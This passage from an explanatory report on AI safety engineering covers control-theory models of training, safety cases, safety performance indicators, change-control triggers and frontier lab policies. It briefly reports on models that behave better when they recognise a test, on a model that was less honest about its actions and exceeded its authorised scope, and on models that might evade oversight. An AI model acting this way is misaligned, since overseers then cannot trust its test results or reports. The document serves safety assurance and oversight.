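Here $w_t$ is the list of weights, $u_t$ the developer's update and $y_t$ a safety score. The terms $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise, and $c$ is a known list of numbers that turns weights into a score. A *Kalman filter* estimates the weights by correcting its prediction with each noisy score, and a feedback rule sets the next update from that estimate. A standard theorem shows that designers can work out the filter and the feedback rule separately and still get the lowest expected loss.

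The model also shows how hard observability is to achieve. With two weights and $c = (1, 1)$, the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give a score of 4, and their scores stay equal after any identical updates. The developer can therefore never tell from the scores which pair the model has, and training noise makes the uncertainty about the difference between the weights grow without limit. This matters only if the developer also cares about a second safety property that depends on that difference.

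A real developer has the opposite problem, because they can read every weight but don't know how the weights determine behaviour. The toy model assumes that this relationship is known and linear. Its controller also minimises an average cost, which is a weaker guarantee than invariance. The noise is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so the score will eventually cross any fixed limit. Perrier presents the model as an illustration. It shows how two layers could share one calculation but provides no safety guarantee for a language model.

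Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, make a broader proposal that they call *data control*. They want to define stability, robustness and sensitivity in general terms for AI systems, then make the definitions precise for static systems (such as an image classifier with fixed weights), non-stationary systems, and dynamic systems (such as an agent whose memory affects its next action).

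Ullrich and colleagues accept that control theory doesn't transfer directly, because it was built on explicit equations and a neural network's behaviour is implicit in what it learned from data. AI systems are also mostly exposed to their surroundings, rather than able to influence them as control systems can. They note that switching from an AI to a traditional system at a safety threshold works more widely than specialised methods, but limits what the AI can do. Their proposal could give engineers a common vocabulary, including a shared definition of stability, but it doesn't make any particular model stable.

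### Two meanings of controllability

In control theory, a system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Without the noise, the weights in Perrier's toy model are controllable in a single step, because the developer can set $u_t$ to the difference between the current weights and the desired ones.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, use the word "controllable" differently. They mean that explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain an AI system while it is running, and that the system remains useful without such signals.

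A system can have either property without the other. Someone who can rewrite all of a model's weights has full formal control over them, but the agent built on that model may still ignore an instruction to stop. Conversely, an operator may be able to shut an agent down at any moment but not steer it into a chosen state. Formal controllability also does not depend on who has control. An attacker who can fine-tune open weights has the same power over them as the developer.

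### Objections and replies

One objection to the control-theoretic approach is that nobody can observe the full state of a deployed system, which includes what users know and intend. Kushwaha and Biron name high-dimensional and partly observable settings as the main obstacle to scaling up the methods they review. Perrier replies that control theorists have tools for estimating hidden states. A simpler reply is that the barrier rule for updates requires only a reliable bound on $h$, which is much less than the full state. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured $h$ will be too high, and a larger sample of the same test won't correct it.

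The dynamics are also unknown, since nobody has an equation that predicts how a month of training will change refusals. Perrier argues that robust and stochastic control are designed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. That is true only if someone can limit the error of the approximation. Developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can build a candidate model, measure it and discard it before anyone uses it. They can therefore apply the barrier rule without predicting the effects of training. They lose this advantage with a system that learns while serving users.

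The objection that open-ended harm has no agreed $h$ is harder to answer. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth substitute differs from their toxicity classifier by at most $\eta$, a margin of $\varepsilon$ on the substitute leaves a margin of at least $\varepsilon - \eta$ on the classifier. Extending this argument to actual harm would require a bound on the difference between the toxicity score and harm. That difference could be large, because a polite, accurate answer about nerve agents could score as perfectly safe.

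Perrier replies that badly specified objectives are a problem for every method based on optimisation, and that worst-case techniques can account for attempts to exploit them. The first point is fair but doesn't strengthen the guarantee, and worst-case techniques also need a limit on how wrong the objective can be. A more modest approach uses several narrow functions, such as one each for messages sent, money spent and the machines an agent can reach, and requires all of them to stay non-negative. STPA can supply candidate functions, because each of its constraints describes a condition that must stay true. Harms that no function covers would still need tests and human judgement.

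Users also adapt, which can change $h$ without any update. Suppose a developer releases the fifth version in the table with a failure rate of 4.05 per cent. If a new jailbreak then spreads and adds 1.5 percentage points, the rate rises to 5.55 per cent, although every update obeyed the rule. The certified region of weights has the same weakness because it assumes a fixed distribution of requests.

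The developer can leave a margin for adaptation. If adaptation between two tests never adds more than 1 percentage point, applying the barrier rule with a limit of 4 per cent keeps the true rate below 5 per cent. The first update could then raise the rate to 1.75 per cent at most. But the figure of 1 point is an assumption about how people will adapt, and past attacks give only a rough estimate of it. Perrier suggests game theory, which can model users or other AI systems as opponents, but the analysis covers only the moves that the analyst includes.

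Limits on actions are much less sensitive to what users learn. The program in front of the email tool stops each account at 20 messages per 10 minutes, even if a jailbreak changes what the model writes. The developer still has to consider how users might adapt when defining the safe set, because an attacker with 50 accounts could send 1,000 messages in 10 minutes without any account exceeding its limit.

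## Keeping a safety case valid as the system changes

A cap on outgoing emails, a refusal test and an estimate of how fast attackers adapt are different kinds of evidence that an AI system is safe. A developer who wants to keep the system in service has to explain how they fit together and which of them still apply after the latest update. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries set out this explanation in a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

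### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of component in a safety case. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the filter catches at least 95 per cent of harmful answers". *Evidence* is a record of fact, such as a test result or a log. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing a broad claim into narrower, testable ones.

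Without an argument linking the evidence to the claim, a reader can't tell how broadly a test result applies. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A system's low score on hacking exercises could support that claim only if the developer also explains why the exercises represent the attacks that matter.

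Each piece of evidence also needs a record of the configuration that produced it and the parts that could affect it. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar rule for field data in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. The manufacturer has to link each measurement to the version of the component it came from. With such records, the staleness rule from the hazard analysis also applies directly to evidence in the safety case, and a stale result no longer supports its claim.

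A claim that has lost its evidence is not the same as a claim that has turned out to be false. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a formalism that keeps the two apart. Subjective Logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. In its usual form, $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it give

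$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

After 98 passed tests and no failures, belief is 0.98, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.02. If a new model then makes all 98 results stale, belief falls to 0 and uncertainty rises to 1, but disbelief stays at 0. If the new model passed six tests and failed two, belief would be 0.6, disbelief 0.2 and uncertainty 0.2. A team that recorded only "supported" or "unsupported" would treat these last two situations alike, although stale results call for new tests and failures call for repairs.

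### The dynamic safety case

The first proposals to use safety cases for the most capable AI models focused on the decision to release them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., October 2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., December 2024) proposed an answer, a management system that helps developers write a safety case and then revise it, partly automatically, as the AI system changes.

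"Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI" takes two ideas from work on self-driving cars. The first is the *checkable safety argument*, which records the links between claims, evidence and the state of the system in a form that software can check. If an engineer replaces a model, a program can list every claim whose evidence came from the old one. The second is the safety performance indicator (SPI) from the UL 4600 safety standard, a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. A program compares each new measurement with the threshold and alerts the people responsible for the claim if the threshold is crossed.

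Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills. The developer lists ways the model could contribute to an attack, chooses test tasks to represent each one, specifies how to run them, and connects the scores to the claims. In the dynamic version, a new score above the threshold undermines the claim that the model can't do the task, along with every claim that depends on it.

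For some models this template is now out of date, and new test results cannot fix it. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company's highest level, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Once a model can carry out serious attacks, its developer needs a different argument. Lee and colleagues describe the alternative, a control argument, in which the developer accepts that the model could cause serious harm but shows that restrictions prevent that harm, that nobody will modify the system to remove them, and that nobody will steal the weights. A control argument therefore relies on claims about filters, access and security that an inability argument did not need, and each claim can fail after a different kind of update.

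A checkable argument can show that evidence has expired, but not that the original reasoning was wrong. Cârlan and colleagues excluded the correctness of the initial argument from the scope of their paper.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, collected up to August 2025, and found that at most 10 per cent connected claims to operational monitoring and decisions about what to do next. They offer a reusable pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that the update followed a change-control procedure, that the new version has no statistically significant degradation, and that the safety performance indicators (SPIs) are within limits set in advance.

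The second condition should be a non-inferiority test, as for any release. Lee and colleagues use a non-inferiority margin elsewhere in the same paper.

### Indicators before and after harm

UL 4600 distinguishes *lagging* indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from *leading* indicators, which give warning of it. For a chatbot, confirmed reports of dangerous answers are a lagging indicator, and the filter's catch rate in a weekly test is a leading one. Ratiu and colleagues note that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires manufacturers to consider whether the indicators need to change when they analyze the safety of each software update.

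An indicator can show that a claim is false but can't prove it true. If the catch rate is below its threshold, the claim about the filter is false, allowing for sampling error. But the claim can also be false when the catch rate meets the threshold, for instance if the weekly test contains no answers in Polish. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests attaching indicators to assumptions as well as claims. Developers can then measure how often a situation occurs instead of assuming it, and a surprising value may reveal a case that the argument overlooked.

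After a violation, the manufacturer investigates the cause and responds in one or more of three ways. It can restrict operation, from driving more slowly to grounding the whole fleet. It can update the product. It can also revise the safety case and its indicators. Revision is the right response when the argument left something out, but it is also a tempting way to avoid restricting operation or updating the product.

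### A filter that falls below its threshold

Suppose a company runs an assistant with a filter on its output. The safety case has two main claims. Claim A is that at most 0.5 per cent of harmful requests receive a harmful answer. Claim B is that reviewers suspend any account within a day of its third blocked answer, which limits how long an attacker can keep trying.

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter misses it, so the company divides claim A into three parts. The model may answer at most 10 per cent of harmful requests (A1), the filter must catch at least 95 per cent of the harmful answers (A2), and every answer must pass through the filter (A3). If all three hold, users receive harmful answers to at most 10% × 5% = 0.5% of harmful requests. The catch rate in A2 is an SPI, with a threshold of 95 per cent. To measure it, the company has people label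 the answers to a set of harmful requests, then counts how many of the harmful answers the filter caught. The log of blocked answers isn't enough to calculate this rate, because it doesn't include the harmful answers the filter missed.

The company now replaces the model and leaves the filter alone.

| Claim | Result with the old model | Parts it depends on | After the model update |
|---|---|---|---|
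| A1: the model answers at most 10% of harmful requests | 9% | Model, system prompt, decoding settings | Stale; a new test gives 8% |
| A2: the filter catches at least 95% of harmful answers | 97% | Filter and everything in A1 | Stale; a new test gives 92% |
| A3: every answer passes through the filter | No bypass found | Routing, servers | Still valid |
| B: reviewers suspend accounts within a day | Passed in a drill | Reviewers, filter, model | Stale; repeat the drill |

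The new catch rate comes from a test in which the model gave harmful answers to 500 of 6,250 harmful requests. The filter caught 460 of those answers, or 92 per cent. A filter with a true catch rate of 95 per cent would catch 460 or fewer in less than one in 100 such tests, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

The share of harmful requests that succeed has risen from 9% × 3% = 0.27% to 8% × 8% = 0.64%, so Claim A is false, and so is any broader claim that relies on it. A company that looked only at the refusal rate would have recorded an improvement, because the new model refuses more often than the old one.

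At 92 per cent, the filter would still fail if the company lowered the threshold to account for the better model. Since the model now answers only 8 per cent of harmful requests, the filter could miss up to 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.25 per cent, of the harmful answers and still meet the overall limit. The threshold would therefore be 93.75 per cent. Even if the filter had passed, the company would have chosen the threshold after seeing the result and used up the margin that the better model provided.

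The company can keep the old model in service, where the old evidence still applies if the rest of the configuration is the same. Meanwhile, engineers retune the filter on the new model's answers and test it on harmful requests that they did not use for tuning. If the filter now catches 96 per cent, the overall rate is 0.32 per cent and claim A has support again. But a stricter filter also blocks more conversations. If the reviewers' queue doubles, a drill at the old volume no longer supports claim B, and the company has to run another before it releases the new model. It doesn't have to repeat the refusal test for A1, because the output filter cannot change what the model writes before filtering.

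### Rules for when a change counts

In this example, the company knows to retest because it has recorded which claims in the safety case depend on the model. Regulators and companies use more general rules. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, with thresholds they describe as illustrative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, and it issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The EU's AI Act applies a "substantial modification" test to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains separate commitments for developers of the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own policies.

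| Rule | Who decides | On what measure | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger (Abraham and Bucknall) | Not settled | Benchmark scores or refusals move past a threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift trigger (the same) | Not settled | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a threshold | The developer updates its documentation |
| Component trigger (the same) | Not settled | Any change to prompts, classifiers, routing, tools and similar parts | The developer discloses the change within a fixed time |
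| FDA change control plan | The FDA authorises the plan and the manufacturer applies it | The change is in the plan and passes the plan's tests | Release without a new submission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, subject to the authorities | An unplanned change affects compliance, or the intended purpose changes | A new conformity assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Reason to think that the case for acceptable risk is materially weaker | An updated risk assessment and model report |
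| Anthropic's policy, 2025 version | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | A comprehensive assessment |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A new frontier model, or a change that makes the earlier reports inapplicable | A new review of capabilities and safeguards |

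The FDA's approach works best for changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. The manufacturer writes a plan that lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company in the example could write such a plan for retraining its filter every week, with a minimum catch rate and a fresh test set each time. It would struggle to write one for a new general-purpose model, because nobody knows such a model's abilities until after training.

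The AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, the kind of feedback loop that performative prediction describes. These provisions cover particular high-risk uses, so they often would not apply to a general chatbot.

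The Code of Practice comes closest to the logic of a safety case, because it requires a developer that has signed it to update its model report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. New tools, further training, a serious incident or a discovery that the old tests were unreliable can all undermine those reasons. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

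This rule is too vague. Abraham and Bucknall object that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with behavioural thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold doesn't help with changes to a system prompt or a filter, which may need no training.

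Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, as the filter example shows. The new model's refusal rate rose from 91 to 92 per cent, which might be too small a change to set off a capability trigger. The filter did not change, so the component trigger would not apply. The new model's wording would probably set off the drift trigger, but that requires only a documentation update. All three triggers could therefore leave the filter untested, whereas a record that the filter's results depend on the model would prompt a retest. The triggers would still be useful to outsiders, who cannot see such records.

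Company rules focus mostly on capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would not obviously have qualified, since it made the model more flattering rather than more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the 2025 framework remains the foundation of the company's approach and relates it to California law and the EU Code. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

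Anthropic's old rule usefully counted accumulated changes, so many small improvements could eventually require an assessment even if none did alone. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around "Risk Reports" and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps". Under the new version, it would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which weakens the link between a failed safety argument and a decision to stop.

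The companies themselves have mostly held final authority. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares their policies at the time, describes escalation to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, approval by internal councils at Google DeepMind, and a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that reports to the leadership and a board committee.

### Safety cases before training continues

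Most of these rules apply to models that are about to reach users or already have. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation much earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

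The proposal followed several interruptions to training. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour. Help Net Security also describes a rule for alerts that works much like an SPI. Staff are expected to pause an activity if a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

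According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜淑情, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation must cover alignment training, isolation of the training environment, and monitoring. A member of another team looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each reviewer has a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

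That last requirement makes the safety case dynamic in Cârlan and colleagues' sense, because new information about one assumption can stop work that depends on it. The evidence differs from that in a release decision because nobody can test the model a training run will produce before the run continues. The case has to rest on tests of the current checkpoint, the strength of the isolation, and how quickly staff can detect trouble and stop the run.

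OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that models need a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to release. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to the outside world. A model that moves to the next stage therefore needs new evidence even if its weights have not changed.

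Feakins and colleagues argue generally that a safety case should begin with early design choices, including whether to remove material about chemical and biological weapons from the training data, and continue until the system goes out of service. They write that much of the work on frontier AI presents a model as safe because its developer tested it at the end and found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also test an engine before release, for example by checking what a bird strike does to it, but their confidence comes mainly from a long series of design decisions that reduced the chance of harm. Once a language model is finished, its developer can no longer cheaply change its training data or architecture.

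The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can predict much of an engine's behaviour from its design, whereas Lee and colleagues emphasise that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. Developers therefore still need late tests, although early decisions can reduce the risk. OpenAI's proposal also only partly answers the objection. It applies to reinforcement learning, which comes after a model's initial training, and Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a safety case by stage because decisions at different stages affect one another.

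GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a safety case has to be kept up to date for later models trained from the same base. OpenAI cancelled the release after internal tests found that the model was less honest about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra and went beyond its authorised scope more readily, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. The results for 6.1 won't show how those models behave, but its two faults are an obvious place to start testing them.

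### Objections from inside and outside the field

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the most familiar failure of safety cases, in which the document approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could write one convincing case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms apply to a misuse of the method. They say a proper safety case involves gathering evidence of risk throughout development and continuing to evaluate the system until it is retired.

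This defends the method well but its likely use less well, since a company under pressure to release may produce the document without following the practice. Even a careful case can make weak evidence look strong. Lee and colleagues illustrate their templates with a government system in which GPT-4o replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0 per cent for two humans and 2.8 per cent for a human and the model. They conclude that the new arrangement is no worse. But the tolerance was 5 per cent, so the system would still have passed if inconsistency had risen by two thirds. Agreement between reviewers also does not show that either is right.

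The developer usually writes the safety case, chooses the tests and profits from the release. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it rushed from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

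OpenAI's dissent report is meant to put an opponent inside the process. It resembles a *risk case*, an argument that a system is dangerous, which some AI researchers want reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. They don't give the authorities' reasons, so this history is not decisive evidence against risk cases. A more serious limitation of the dissent report is that the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, according to 卜. Lee and colleagues would add an outside validator, either a government body or an accredited company, and a registry that keeps each approved version so reviewers can trace what changed.

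Thresholds create another incentive problem. A team that must keep a filter's catch rate above 95 per cent can either improve the filter or fill the test with harmful answers that are easy to recognise. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that any threshold creates this incentive, and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret tests, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

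Ratiu and colleagues propose *meta-SPIs*, indicators that check whether the other indicators work. One would raise an alarm if real harm occurred while every lower-level indicator looked normal, and another if a high-level claim failed without any warning from the claims beneath it. In the filter example, a confirmed series of dangerous answers while the catch rate stood at 97 per cent would be evidence against the test. Meta-SPIs are harder to game because they depend on events outside the team's test set, but they may respond only after someone has been hurt. They also depend on users reporting the harm, which a user who wanted the dangerous answer will not do.

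Keeping a safety case valid takes considerable resources when models change every few weeks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, and that the stricter training environments caused significant costs and delays. Cârlan and colleagues' semi-automatic revision and Lee and colleagues' reusable modules could reduce the paperwork, but they help less with testing because a new model still makes most of the old results out of date.

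British safety regulation requires the owner of a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest applying this principle to the risk that remains in frontier AI. For ordinary harms, it would spare a developer from rerunning every test after a trivial change. It would excuse far fewer tests if the possible harm is a catastrophe, because very few would then cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer that could not afford those tests at its current pace would have to release less often.
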